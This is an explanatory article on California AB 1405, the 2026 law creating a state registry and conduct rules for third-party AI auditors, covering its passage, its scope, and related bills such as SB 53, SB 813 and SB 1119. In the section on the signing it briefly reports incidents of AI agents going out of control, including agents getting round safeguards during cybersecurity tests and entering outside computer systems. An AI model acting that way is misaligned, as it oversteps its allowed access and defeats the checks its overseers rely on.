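# California AB 1405: the state registry and ethics rules for third-party AI auditors

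## What the law does and how it was passed

Assembly Bill 1405 (AB 1405) is a California law that regulates the people and firms that audit artificial intelligence systems for others. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 9 September 2026, and it adds sections 11549.80 to 11549.86 to the state's Government Code. The Government Operations Agency (GovOps) must open a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that day, only registered auditors may offer, sell or carry out an audit of the controls a company needs to keep its AI within state law. Unlike most AI legislation, which places duties on the companies that build or use AI, AB 1405 places duties on those companies' auditors.

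### What a third-party audit is

AB 1405's author modeled the bill on financial auditing. A company's managers prepare its accounts. Shareholders and banks rely on those accounts but cannot inspect the ledgers themselves, and they know that managers have reasons to make a bad year look better. So an outside accountant examines the records, checks a sample of transactions against invoices and bank statements, and signs an opinion on whether the accounts are fair. The accountant is the auditor, the company is the auditee, and the shareholders and banks are the readers. The audit is "third-party" because the auditor is outside the company, unlike the internal audit staff whom many large firms employ.

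The auditee usually chooses and pays the auditor, while the benefit goes largely to the report's readers, so an auditor who hopes for repeat business has a motive to be lenient. Much of the law on accountants is meant to curb that motive, as are many of the rules in AB 1405.

In an AI audit, the auditee is a company that builds or uses an AI system, and the readers might be a regulator, a hospital deciding whether to buy a diagnostic tool, or the company's own board. The auditor may test the system itself, but often examines the company's internal controls, which are the procedures, checks and systems it uses to comply with rules. For example, a firm might require two signatures on every large payment to prevent embezzlement, and an AI developer might require a named officer to read the safety test results before a model is released. An auditor can check whether such a control would work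 if staff followed it, and then whether they did.

The terms "attestation" and "accreditation" also come from the older auditing profession. An attestation is an accountant's formal conclusion, under published professional standards, on whether a statement or a set of controls meets stated criteria. It need not concern money. For example, an accountant can attest that a data centre's access controls worked as described between January and June. Accreditation is an outside body's formal recognition that a person or firm is competent to do a certain kind of audit.

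### SB 53, the leading example of something to audit

Auditors who check compliance need a rule to check against, and California's best-known rule for the most advanced AI is SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. It became law on 29 September 2025 (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025). The law covers developers who work with models trained using more than a set, very large amount of computing power, and those with yearly revenue above $500 million must disclose more, according to Bloomberg Government's *Newsom Signs First-in-US AI Safety Report Rules* (2025).

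The central duty falls on these "large frontier developers". Each must write a frontier AI framework, a document describing how it approaches certain safety matters in its most advanced models, and publish it on its website. It must also implement and comply with the framework. This matters to an auditor because it means a company can be in breach of its own published description of its practice.

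SB 53 also requires developers to report certain safety incidents. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September 2025 analysis of the bill, they must do so within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent threat. The bill prohibits retaliation against employees who report certain risks or breaches.

Suppose a developer's framework promises to test, before every major release, whether the model can help with biological weapons, and to halt the release if the results pass a set threshold. An auditor could request the test records for the last three releases, compare their dates with the launch dates, find out who had the authority to halt a launch, and check whether anyone had ever used it. These checks could establish whether the developer kept its promises without requiring the auditor to judge whether the threshold was adequate.

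### The statute in outline

CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) reproduces the enacted text and the bill's history. Under the law, an AI auditor registers with GovOps, pays an annual fee, and describes its services, credentials and audit procedure. GovOps posts most of this information online with a registration number. From 1 January 2029, an unregistered person may not offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit", which the law defines as an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems for an AI system or model that are necessary for compliance with state law. Registered auditors must stay independent of the auditee, must not review their own work, must assign a competent team, and must give the auditee a signed report that states the audit's limitations. They must keep their evidence for at least ten years. Any natural person may report misconduct through the GovOps website. GovOps may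 investigate, and a violation is grounds for removal from the registry and referral to the Attorney General, but the auditor first gets written notice and a chance to fix or contest the matter. Licensed accountants who follow their own profession's rules are exempt from several of these requirements. The statute does not require any company to have an audit.

### From enrollment to registry

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a Democratic Assembly member from Orinda, introduced AB 1405 on 21 February 2025. Her first version would have required auditors, from 1 January 2027, to enroll with GovOps before conducting any AI audit that a state statute required an independent third party to perform. The Assembly's privacy committee, which Bauer-Kahan chairs, approved the bill by 11 votes to 1 on 1 April, and the full Assembly passed it by 62 to 4 on 2 June. In early July, the Senate Judiciary Committee approved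 it by 11 to 1 and the Senate Governmental Organization Committee by 11 to 2.

On 18 August 2025 the Senate Appropriations Committee moved the bill to its suspense file, a holding list for bills that would cost the state money. The committee kept it there on 29 August, and the bill did not advance. The likely reason was cost. GovOps expected to spend between $5 million and $10 million a year on building the website, staffing the programme and handling complaints. That estimate refers to an "enrollment" system, so it seems to predate the final text, which also tasked the agency with investigations.

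California's legislature sits in two-year sessions, and a bill that stalls in the first year can come back in the second. The Appropriations Committee released AB 1405 on 13 August 2026 by 5 votes to 2. On 25 August the Senate rewrote the bill, replacing enrollment with registration, moving the date to 2029, exempting accountants, giving GovOps a limited power to investigate, and changing many of the individual rules. The Senate passed the new text on 30 August by 29 to 10. Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote SB 53, presented it on the floor. The Assembly accepted the changes the same day by 60 to 6. The bill reached the governor on 9 September, and he signed it that day.

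Every committee vote came before the rewrite, and the legislature passed the new text only five days after it appeared. The Senate's floor analysis referred members to the Judiciary Committee's July 2025 paper for a fuller discussion, but that paper describes a bill with a different scope and start date. Much of the official reasoning behind AB 1405 therefore concerns an earlier version of the bill. It still explains why the legislature wanted regulated auditors, but it is a poor guide to what any particular clause now means.

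### The pairing with SB 813

AB 1405 became law alongside SB 813, a bill by Senator Jerry McNerney under which GovOps designates "independent verification organizations" (IVOs), auditors that have shown expertise in assessing AI risk. The two bills started out separately. In mid-2025, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025), SB 813 was about liability. If a private body chosen by the Attorney General had certified a developer's model, courts would have presumed that the developer was not liable for harm the model caused.

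By 2026 McNerney's bill, SB 813, had changed so that it could build on Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, analysing a 2026 version of SB 813, described a scheme in which the state would choose the IVOs from among qualified auditors, and called them "effectively super-auditors". In a letter of 22 June 2026 to Bauer-Kahan, Deb (2026), a senior vice president at the philanthropic investor Omidyar Network, called SB 813 the "companion bill" and the pair a "two-tiered, voluntary framework". The word "voluntary" fit the June versions of the bills better than it fits AB 1405 as enacted, because auditors must now register to sell a covered audit, though companies can still choose not to have one.

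The final versions of AB 1405 and SB 813 share a definition of "covered AI audit", according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). AB 1405 is Chapter 178 of the year's statutes, and CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) lists SB 813 as Chapter 179. Both also trace back to a group of experts on frontier AI that Newsom had convened earlier, whose draft report of March 2025 stressed third-party auditing. Governor of California (2025) presented SB 53 as building on that group's work, and Sen. Jerry McNerney's office said the same of SB 813 in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

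### The signing and the weeks after

Events in the summer of 2026 probably helped both bills. MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, linked the bills to a run of incidents in which AI agents had gone out of control. In one case, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had got round safeguards during cybersecurity tests and entered outside computer systems. *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (Fox-Sowell, 2026) quotes a statement in which Newsom also pointed to "recent incidents", saying the concerns they raised bore out California's long-held view that AI needs meaningful safeguards. He added that the scale of the technology called for action at every level of government, and that the federal government should produce "robust, national regulations".

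Nine days later, on 18 September, Newsom issued an executive order on AI safety (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). According to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), the order directed agencies to fast-track both AB 1405 and SB 813. AB 1405 requires GovOps to set up the registry "no later than" 1 January 2029, so the agency could open it sooner. The ban on unregistered auditors has a fixed starting date, which an executive order cannot change.

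### Bauer-Kahan's case for auditing

Her statement on the bill stayed almost word for word the same from the first committee hearing to the last floor vote. In it, she argues that independent audits can make AI more transparent and less risky, as financial audits do for capital markets. She says these audits can identify risks, verify that a company meets legal and ethical standards, and build public trust. The bill sets minimum standards of transparency, competence and ethics for the auditors. On the day of the signing, she said, "We cannot expect industry to simply grade its own homework" (Ramos, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*).

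The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405* (2025), the staff analysis for the bill's first hearing, gives the fuller argument. It starts from the difficulty of judging an AI system from outside. Hardly anyone can tell why an algorithm that weighs essays, grades and activities rejected a particular college applicant, though anyone can check whether a calculator adds correctly. Trade secrecy keeps most outsiders from investigating further.

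The committee's best example is a flight-booking program that American Airlines began using in the 1960s and extended to other airlines in the 1980s. An audit then found that the program put American's own flights at the top of the results even when they were longer or more expensive. When Congress investigated, the airline's president defended the practice and said the airline had built the system for that purpose. Because the program was working as intended, a company testing its own software for faults would have found none, and it took someone with other interests to see a problem.

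The analysis also cites weaker evidence, including a 2024 KPMG survey of more than 1,800 companies in which 91 per cent of business leaders called regular audits the most effective way to ensure ethical use of AI. KPMG sells audits, and it published the survey in a release about AI in financial reporting, where outside audits are already routine. The figure is therefore little evidence of what a chatbot developer would welcome.

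The Senate Judiciary Committee added that the state lacks the staff and expertise to examine AI systems itself, so any audit requirement would depend on private auditors. It also said that audit records can later help show in court whether a company took reasonable care. The committee expected mandatory audits, which AB 1405 does not require, to set a minimum standard for all companies and stop them from competing by skimping on safety.

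### Supporters and opponents

CalMatters lists nine organisations in support of the bill:

- the AI developer Anthropic
- A-LIGN, a firm that sells compliance audits
- Fathom, the sponsor of SB 813
- Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children and technology
- Omidyar Network
- the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy
- Oakland Privacy
- TechEquity Action
- Transparency Coalition.ai

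Oakland Privacy argued that companies that had never bought an audit would soon need one under rules then being prepared, and that a registry would help them find an auditor. TechEquity Action pointed to automated systems with error rates above 90 per cent that had affected people's unemployment benefits and health insurance, and said that independent audits might have caught the errors earlier.

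Anthropic was not on the Senate's list of supporters on 26 August 2026 but was on the next day's, just after the rewrite. It called the bill a "simple but important step" towards a supply of qualified auditors. OpenAI is not on the legislature's list at all. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, announced the company's support for AB 1405, SB 813 and two other California bills. The announcement came on 9 September, the day of the signing and ten days after the last vote, too late to affect the legislature's votes. Lehane wrote that OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of the four bills, without saying which, and had changed its mind because of a recent jump in capabilities. He also made clear that OpenAI would prefer Congress to require independent assessments nationally.

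The opponents were mostly trade associations: the Business Software Alliance (BSA), the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer and Communications Industry Association, TechCA and TechNet. CalMatters also lists the California Board of Accountancy, which licenses the state's accountants, as an opponent. The Senate's list of opponents on 25 August, the day of the rewrite, does not include the board, perhaps because the new exemption for accountants had satisfied it.

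BSA made the most developed case against the bill. It wrote in 2025 that AI auditing was immature because the field lacked comprehensive standards for audits, a framework for auditors' professional conduct, and enough resources to do the work. But AB 1405 set out to provide a framework for auditors' conduct, so the letter reads more like an objection to AB 1018, another Bauer-Kahan bill, which would have forced private companies to commission audits. BSA preferred impact assessments, in which a company examines the likely effects of its own system.

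By August 2026, BSA was making an argument more specific to the bill. It said that different risks call for different remedies, and that a general framework for auditors could commit the state to audits before anyone had shown that audits were the right remedy. After the signing, David London, BSA's head of state government relations, told MLex that California should build on national and international standards work instead of adding a separate regime.

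The two sides disagree mainly about what should come first. BSA wanted the legislature to identify a problem, then choose a remedy, and only then regulate the people who supply it. Bauer-Kahan's supporters feared that an audit requirement would take effect when nobody trustworthy was available to do the audits. Her committee's staff conceded in 2025 that the field had no comprehensive standard, but replied that developers' tests of their own systems were just as unregulated. That is a fair answer to anyone who would rely on self-testing, but a weaker answer to BSA's later argument, because a legislature that has built a registry and charges fees for it will find audits the convenient answer to the next AI problem, whether or not they are the best one.

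## Which audits and which auditors are covered

Which AI audits AB 1405 regulates depends on how it defines an AI auditor and a covered AI audit. Bauer-Kahan's first draft of February 2025 already contained the definition of the auditor, almost word for word, while the definition of the audit dates from the rewrite of 25 August 2026. The two definitions do not quite fit together, which causes some of the doubts about the law's scope.

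### The words of the definitions

In the enacted text, which CalMatters reproduces, an AI auditor is a "person, partnership, or corporation" that assesses an AI model or system "on behalf of a third party". A covered AI audit has to meet four conditions:

- It is "an audit".
- Its purpose is "to assess internal controls, processes, or systems".
- The company has put those controls in place "for an AI system or model".
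- The controls are "necessary for compliance with state law".

AB 1405 does not define "audit". In ordinary professional use, an audit compares something with set criteria and ends in a conclusion. The law's reporting rules fit that meaning, since they require the auditor to state results and sign them. But consulting firms also sell "readiness reviews", in which they go through the same controls and tell the client informally what an auditor would find. It seems more sensible to decide whether these reviews are covered by the work done than by the name on the contract, since otherwise any firm could avoid the registry by renaming its service. Many consultants who do not think of themselves as auditors may then have to register.

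The phrase "internal controls, processes, or systems" probably does not cover the AI system itself, because it refers to what a company has implemented *for* an AI system, such as an incident log or a filter that blocks dangerous answers. The filter is an awkward case because it is often an AI model itself, and the natural way to test it is to attack the model it protects.

The third condition excludes very little. AB 1405 uses a definition of AI from elsewhere in the Government Code, which covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs. The definition has no threshold of size, cost or danger, so it includes film-recommendation programs as well as frontier models.

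The main limit on which audits are covered is therefore the phrase "necessary for compliance with state law". Grammatically, "necessary" describes the controls being audited, so an audit can qualify even if no one ordered it. Read strictly, the phrase covers only controls that a Californian law prescribes. Read loosely, it also covers any control without which the company would probably break some state law. The difference is large, because a great deal of law applies to AI without mentioning it. *California AG's Legal Advisory on the Application of Existing Laws to AI* reminds companies of their duties under the state's consumer protection, civil rights, competition and data privacy laws. On the loose reading, an audit of almost any control on almost any commercial AI product would qualify.

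Another clause favours the strict reading. It requires each registered auditor to give GovOps a list of the "California laws or regulations under which" it conducts covered audits. The word "under" fits an audit tied to SB 53 more naturally than one tied to the general rule against deceiving customers. The clause also suggests that "state law" means California law and includes regulations as well as statutes.

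It is also unclear whether the law covers audits against a standard other than state law. Suppose a firm certifies a developer against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, and never mentions California. Some of the controls it examines will also be necessary to comply with SB 53. The Assembly's August 2026 analysis described the bill as reaching "any audit conducted to assess compliance with state law", which would exclude the ISO audit. The enacted text could include it, because coverage depends on what the controls are necessary for rather than on which standard the auditor applies.

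In AB 1405's phrase "on behalf of a third party", the third party is whoever the auditor works for, although people in the field usually use the term for the auditor. The better reading of the phrase covers any client, including the auditee. A lawyer could argue that the auditee is already a party to the audit, so only an outsider such as an investor can be a "third" one. But that reading would exclude audits that the auditee orders and pays for, and the law is meant to curb the conflict of interest in those audits. An investor who hires an auditor to examine a start-up also counts as a third party, although AB 1405 requires the auditor to give the report to the start-up and does not mention the investor.

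### How the definition changed

AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, contains the bill's earlier wording. Under that wording, an audit of an AI system or model was a "covered audit" only if a state statute required the company to get one from an independent third party. This test was easy to apply, since anyone could look up whether a statute required an audit, but no audit would have met it at the time. The Senate Judiciary Committee observed in July 2025 that no such requirement existed, and presented the bill as a way to have reliable auditors ready if the law later required audits.

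The enacted definition is wider because it includes voluntary audits. For example, a developer may choose to hire a firm to check whether staff follow the procedures that SB 53 makes binding. The 2025 bill would not have covered that audit, but under the enacted law the firm must be on the registry from 2029.

The new wording is also narrower, because the 2025 wording referred to an audit of the AI system or model, while the new wording refers to the controls around it. If a statute required every seller of a hospital triage program to have an outsider measure how often the program misses a heart attack, the 2025 bill would have covered that work. Under the enacted text, an unregistered statistician could probably do it, as long as the job was only to measure the program's errors and not to judge the seller's procedures for catching them.

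The drafting history of SB 813, which ended up with the same definition as AB 1405, suggests that the legislature did not mean "internal controls" to include a model's behaviour. In June 2026 SB 813 covered audits to verify whether an AI system or model itself complied with state law, as well as assessments against a higher safety standard. In July the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, responding to comments from interested groups, proposed basing the minimum standard on how effectively the AI system operated and how well its internal controls were designed and implemented. By the end of August only the controls remained. Legislators drop words for many reasons, but a court that read "internal controls" as including a model's behaviour would have to explain why they removed wording that plainly covered the model.

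In 2025, a coalition that included the California Chamber of Commerce and TechCA complained of the bill's "vague definitions". On scope, that complaint fits the enacted law better than the version the coalition opposed. Deciding whether an audit is covered now requires judging what the audit is for and which controls a company could do without, whereas before it required finding a statute.

### Offer, sell or conduct

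The 2025 bill required enrollment only before "conducting" a covered audit, while the enacted ban adds "offer" and "sell". "Offer" covers a firm that advertises an audit or bids for one, even if it never wins the contract. "Sell" covers a consultancy that signs the contract and has a specialist laboratory do the fieldwork. "Conduct" covers the laboratory, and also a charity that audits for free.

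Employees who do the fieldwork almost certainly don't need to register separately from their firm. The rules of conduct distinguish the "registered AI auditor" from the "individuals assigned" to an audit, which makes sense only if the firm registers and its staff work under that registration. It is less clear whether a freelance specialist the firm hires for a week must register, because the freelancer is a separate business that conducts part of a covered audit.

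The dates could also leave firms in breach of the law. The ban starts on 1 January 2029, which is also GovOps's deadline for opening the registry and the day from which it must issue registration numbers. If GovOps waited until then, a firm in the middle of an audit would be breaking the law until its number arrived. GovOps could avoid this by opening the registry early, as the law permits, but only if it also accepted registrations before that date.

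Law firms' early notes to clients describe the scope more loosely than the statute does. Wiley's *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments* (2026) summarises AB 1405 as placing duties on those "offering or conducting AI audits", omitting the statute's limit to controls or to state law. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) treats AB 1405 and SB 813 together as a state-recognised auditing framework like those in Connecticut and Virginia, and advises organisations that rely on AI to follow developments closely. That advice is sensible for a company that buys audits, but a laboratory that only tests models might conclude from Wiley's summary that it has to register, when the enacted definition probably excludes it.

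### Safety frameworks and dangerous-capability tests

An audit of whether a large developer follows its SB 53 framework is the clearest case of a covered AI audit. SB 53 makes the framework binding, and the Attorney General enforces that duty through a civil penalty. AB 1405 also requires the auditor's report to describe whether the auditee has "implemented and adhered to" the internal safety protocols within the audit's scope, which is nearly the same as what an SB 53 framework audit checks.

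A control can be necessary for compliance even if the developer chose it. No statute requires two officers to approve each release, but as long as a developer's SB 53 framework calls for two approvals, releasing a model with one breaches SB 53. This does not apply to a small developer that SB 53 does not oblige to have a framework. If the small developer copies a large one's framework as good practice, an auditor could do the same work there without needing to register, unless some other California law made the controls necessary.

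Tests for dangerous capabilities are much less likely to fall within the definition. Suppose an outside laboratory asks an unreleased model 500 questions about growing pathogens and reports how many the model answered usefully. The laboratory is an "AI auditor" under AB 1405 because it assesses a model for a client. It has not conducted a covered AI audit, though, because it did not assess any controls. It may be able to register but does not have to.

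The argument for covering the laboratory is that if the developer's framework promises outside testing before release, SB 53 makes that testing necessary. But the laboratory is carrying out the process, not assessing it. An accountant who checks whether the company commissioned the test, and whether anyone read the result before launch, is auditing the control that the laboratory is part of.

The distinction is less clear when a laboratory tests safeguards instead of capabilities. If a developer promises in its framework to filter questions about pathogens, and a laboratory spends two weeks trying to get past the filter, the laboratory is assessing something the developer implemented for the model and needs in order to comply. The work then falls outside the bill only if it isn't an "audit", which may depend largely on whether the laboratory reports a success rate or gives an opinion on whether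 the safeguard is good enough to meet the promise.

SB 813 gives some support to the reading that excludes pure testing. Under its closing section, an independent verification organization can register with GovOps without auditing compliance with state law, so legislators apparently expected some of these organizations to assess risk without doing compliance audits. But the same law defines such an organization as a kind of AI auditor, and an AI auditor as someone who conducts a "covered audit", so its drafting is not a reliable guide either.

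### In-house auditors and lawyers

A company's internal audit department assesses the company's controls and reports to its board. It is not an "AI auditor" because it does not work on behalf of a third party. However, AB 1405's ban on unregistered audits applies to any "person" who conducts a covered AI audit, and the definition of a covered AI audit does not mention a third party. Taken literally, the bill bars the department from conducting these audits unless it registers, but only AI auditors can register. Even if GovOps registered the department, the independence rules would stop it from auditing its own employer.

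A court is unlikely to accept that result. It would outlaw the internal checks that regulators elsewhere encourage, and every rule in the statute is written for an auditor and a separate auditee. A large group of companies could still have difficulty if the parent keeps its auditors in one subsidiary and sends them to inspect another. The auditors would then be doing work for a separate legal person, and the group would have to argue that the two subsidiaries count as one.

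Lawyers pose a more serious problem. Suppose a developer asks its law firm to find out, in confidence, whether its staff are following its SB 53 framework. The firm interviews engineers, reads the test records and writes a memorandum listing three failures. The firm could count as an auditor under AB 1405 because it is a partnership, has a client and has examined controls that state law requires. The bill has special provisions for licensed accountants but none for lawyers, which suggests that the legislature considered both professions and chose to accommodate only accountants.

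The firm would respond that it gave legal advice, not an audit, in a memorandum that only the client will rely on. Communications between lawyer and client are normally privileged, which is hard to reconcile with an agency's power to investigate auditors and demand information from them. California's Supreme Court also has separate authority over the practice of law, and judges would want clearer statutory language before concluding that the legislature had required lawyers to register with a second regulator. Ordinary legal advice therefore probably falls outside AB 1405. But a firm that signs a conclusion for the developer to show to customers is doing an auditor's work, and so is a technical consultant whom the firm hires to test controls under privilege. A broad exception for lawyers would give companies an easy way to obtain an audit without any of AB 1405's rules.

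### Bias tests and uninvited testing

Suppose an employer asks a statistician to test a program that screens job applicants. The program passes 60 of every 100 men and 40 of every 100 women, so women pass at two-thirds of the men's rate. That is below the four-fifths that American regulators have long used as a rough warning sign of discrimination. There are two reasons to think AB 1405 does not cover this test. The statistician measured what the program does without examining any control, and civil rights law mainly forbids a result without prescribing a procedure for avoiding it.

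The employer's wider testing programme could still bring the job within the law. If the company relies on quarterly tests to comply with civil rights law, then under the loose reading of "necessary" those tests are a control. In that case, someone who reviews whether the tests happen and whether anyone acts on them conducts a covered AI audit. Many firms would sell the measurement and the review together, and would then need to register.

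SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, is a different employment law that presents a much easier case. Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) explains that an employer relying primarily on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone would have to have a human corroborate the system's output. Because the statute itself prescribes this control, an outside auditor who samples 50 dismissals to check whether the human reviewers examined the evidence or merely clicked "approve" conducts a covered AI audit under any reading of AB 1405.

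Academics and journalists often test products without being asked. The Assembly committee praised two such efforts in its analysis of SB 813. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported racial disparities in COMPAS, a program that predicts whether offenders will commit further crimes. In 2020 users noticed that Twitter's image-cropping tool favoured white faces over Black ones, which the company later confirmed. AB 1405 would not have covered either effort, because the testers had no client and, as outsiders, could see only outputs.

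Suppose a reporter obtains a developer's leaked internal records, compares them with its published framework and shows that the company skipped tests it had promised. The reporter has assessed internal controls that SB 53 makes necessary, and the ban, which applies to any "person", does not depend on having a client. But if this counted as an "audit", Californians would need a state registration to publish such an investigation, which would raise an obvious free speech problem. A court would almost certainly avoid the problem by reading "audit" to mean a professional engagement. An academic whom the developer hired to make the same comparison would probably have to register.

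### Firms and laws from other states

The ban does not mention the auditor's location. A Texas firm that sells a San Francisco developer an audit of its SB 53 controls is making a sale in California, and having its staff in Austin should not exempt it. Such firms can register, since AB 1405 requires only "business contact information". The firm has a stronger argument that the ban does not apply if the developer is also in Texas and California's only connection to the audit is that its law applies to the developer's product. The ban's wording still covers that audit, because California law requires the controls. But courts generally presume that a state legislature means to regulate only conduct within its borders, and this audit would take place entirely outside them.

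An audit required only by another state's law may still fall within the definition, even though "state law" means California's. In May 2026 the Illinois legislature passed SB 315, which largely copies SB 53 but adds a yearly independent audit, including a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls. A developer subject to both laws will probably use one set of controls to comply with them. If so, an auditor who examines those controls for Illinois is also examining controls that California requires, and the enacted definition does not depend on which state required the audit. The auditor's best counterargument is that the audit's purpose was to assess compliance with Illinois law, but this fits the Assembly's summary of the bill better than it fits the text.

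### The clause on existing audits

Section 11549.86 may also exempt that auditor. It provides that nothing in AB 1405 shall "impede, delay, or otherwise affect" an audit required under any other statute or regulation that becomes operative before "the effective dates of this chapter". The clause covers only required audits, so it does not protect a voluntary check of an SB 53 framework. It is not expressly limited to California statutes.

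The Senate added the clause on 9 July 2025 and set it to expire on 1 January 2027, the day enrollment was to begin. In that form, it was clearly meant to let audits required by other laws go ahead before the state had a list of auditors. The rewrite of August 2026 moved the start of the scheme to 2029 and removed the expiry date, which made the exception permanent, at least on paper.

The size of the exception depends on what "effective dates" means. A California statute normally takes effect on 1 January of the year after it is signed, which for AB 1405 is 1 January 2027, but its registry and ban need not begin until 1 January 2029. The plural "dates" fits the start of the registry and ban better than the single day the statute takes effect.

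The choice matters most for SB 1119, a law on companion chatbots that Newsom signed the day after AB 1405. Tobey and colleagues describe SB 1119 as the only American law that requires companion chatbot operators to undergo independent child safety audits. According to the legislature's digest on CalMatters, the auditor must report on whether the operator set up compliance policies and followed them. Such policies are controls necessary for compliance with state law, so the audit clearly meets AB 1405's definition.

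GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) notes that most bills signed in one year take effect the next January. If SB 1119 follows that rule, it takes effect on 1 January 2027. If "effective dates" means 2027, SB 1119 starts on the same day as AB 1405, and its auditors will have to register from 2029. If it means 2029, SB 1119 starts first, and AB 1405 may not "affect" its audits, even in 2035. An auditor could then check a chatbot's protections for children without ever appearing on the state's registry of AI auditors.

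The legislature probably did not want this. The drafters may have deleted the 2027 expiry date only because it made no sense once the scheme moved to 2029, and then forgotten to replace it. A court could limit the clause's effect by reading it as a rule about timing, so that AB 1405 cannot stop or postpone an audit but can still govern who performs it. However, the words "otherwise affect" make that reading harder to support.

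There is also an argument for leaving SB 1119's audits out of AB 1405. An earlier version of SB 1119 (California Legislature, *SB 1119*) required the Attorney General to write rules on auditors' eligibility and independence by 1 January 2028, with the first audits due within 180 days of the rules. The audits could therefore have begun by the end of June 2028, six months before the registry had to open, and the auditors would already have been subject to the Attorney General's rules.

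### Universities, nonprofits and the word "person"

AB 1405's list of possible auditors covers persons, partnerships and corporations, and SB 813 adds "academic institution" and "nonprofit". The governor signed both bills on the same day, and lawyers commonly argue that when a legislature names something in one statute and omits it from a related one, the omission was deliberate. By that reasoning, a university laboratory could be an AI auditor under SB 813 but not under AB 1405.

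The argument is weak. Section 17 of the Government Code defines "person" for the whole code to include firms, associations, organisations, limited liability companies and corporations. AB 1405 is part of that code and does not define "person" differently. Most nonprofits and private universities are corporations in any case. The general definition also covers limited liability companies, a form that many small consultancies take but that AB 1405's own list omits. Coverage of public universities is less certain, because section 17 does not name government bodies.

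The lists probably differ only because AB 1405's list dates from February 2025, and the August rewrite kept it while replacing nearly everything around it.

### What GovOps could settle by regulation

AB 1405 allows GovOps to adopt regulations "reasonably necessary to effectuate the purposes" of the law, after the usual public notice and comment. These regulations could settle several doubts about scope. GovOps could define an audit as an outside engagement that ends in a conclusion, which would exclude internal audit departments, reporters and most legal advice. It could limit "necessary" controls to those that a California statute or regulation prescribes, and publish a list of those laws. It could also state whether testing safeguards counts as an audit, and whether freelance specialists may work under a firm's registration.

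An informal page of questions and answers would be quicker, but California agencies may not enforce general rules that they have not adopted through the formal process. A regulation also cannot change the statute. If the definition covers only controls, GovOps could not require registration for tests of a model's behaviour alone, and it could not add a new expiry date to the clause on existing audits. It could publish its reading of "effective dates", but a court could disagree. The legislature could remove that doubt with a one-line amendment, which it could pass in its 2027 or 2028 session, before the ban begins.

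## Whether any law requires an AI audit

AB 1405 places its duties on auditors and state agencies, so a company that never hires an auditor cannot break it. The closing section of SB 813, in the enacted text that GovBuddy reproduces, explicitly provides that no company has to engage an IVO or undergo a covered AI audit to develop, deploy or operate AI in California.

Registered auditors will have only voluntary audits to do unless another law requires audits. Legislative staff looked for such a law in California on 1 July 2026 and found none. By mid-September, California had a law requiring audits for companion chatbots, and Illinois had one for the largest AI developers.

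### The clauses that California gave up

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), the staff paper behind that July finding, lists bills that had tried to require independent audits. Five of them date from 2025:

| Bill | Whom the audit clause would have bound | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Large developers of frontier models, every year | Became law without the clause |
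| SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots, at regular intervals | Became law without the clause |
| AB 1064 | Developers of AI products for children, at regular intervals | Newsom vetoed the bill |
| SB 503 | Developers of AI used in health care | Had lost the clause by July 2026 |
| AB 1018 | Developers of systems that make or assist "consequential decisions" | Still had the clause in July 2026, while awaiting a Senate vote |

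The audit clause left out of the enacted SB 53 would have suited AB 1405 best. Each year, an outside auditor would have assessed whether the developer followed its own safety protocol. The auditor would have had access to whatever material the work reasonably required, and the results would have gone to the Attorney General. The enacted SB 53 still requires the developer to follow its framework, but lets the developer decide whether to have an outsider check.

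Newsom's veto of AB 1064 is weak evidence that he disliked audits, because the bill probably no longer contained its audit clause. The California Legislature's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reports that the Senate had already removed several provisions that drew opposition. It describes the final bill as a ban on offering children chatbots that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or engage in similar behaviour.

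SB 503 probably became law. The Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) announces a new requirement that developers of clinical decision tools take reasonable steps against known or predictable bias, which is also the subject of SB 503. The announcement does not mention an audit.

### SB 1119, the mandate that passed

Two closely related chatbot bills were still pending in the last days of the 2026 session. GovBuddy's *AB 2023* (2026) records that one went to the Senate's inactive file on 30 August at the request of Senator Steve Padilla. The other, Padilla's SB 1119, received final approval the next day, 39–0, and Newsom signed it on 10 September. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reported that OpenAI supported the law, which is named after Adam Raine, a Californian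 teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after using ChatGPT.

AB 2023 preserves the original, stricter plan, under which operators would have had an audit every year. The Attorney General would have certified the auditors, written their ethical and professional rules, received every full report and published an annual review of the findings. SB 1119 had a similar design in the spring. In *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), the Senate Committee on Appropriations expected "significant" one-time costs for the rules and "major" yearly costs for the public review.

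The enacted SB 1119, which GovBuddy reproduces, requires less of everyone. A chatbot already on the market needs its first child safety audit by 1 January 2029, and one launched later needs it before launch. Audits then follow every two years. An operator also needs an audit before releasing a substantial modification if its own risk assessment shows an increased risk to children. One audit can cover a set of comparable chatbots.

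The audit requirement applies only to operators that let children use their chatbots, so a company can avoid it by barring minors. Until 2032, it also exempts any operator with less than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A start-up whose chatbot is popular with teenagers could therefore operate for several years without an audit, while a much larger competitor with fewer young users has to pay for one.

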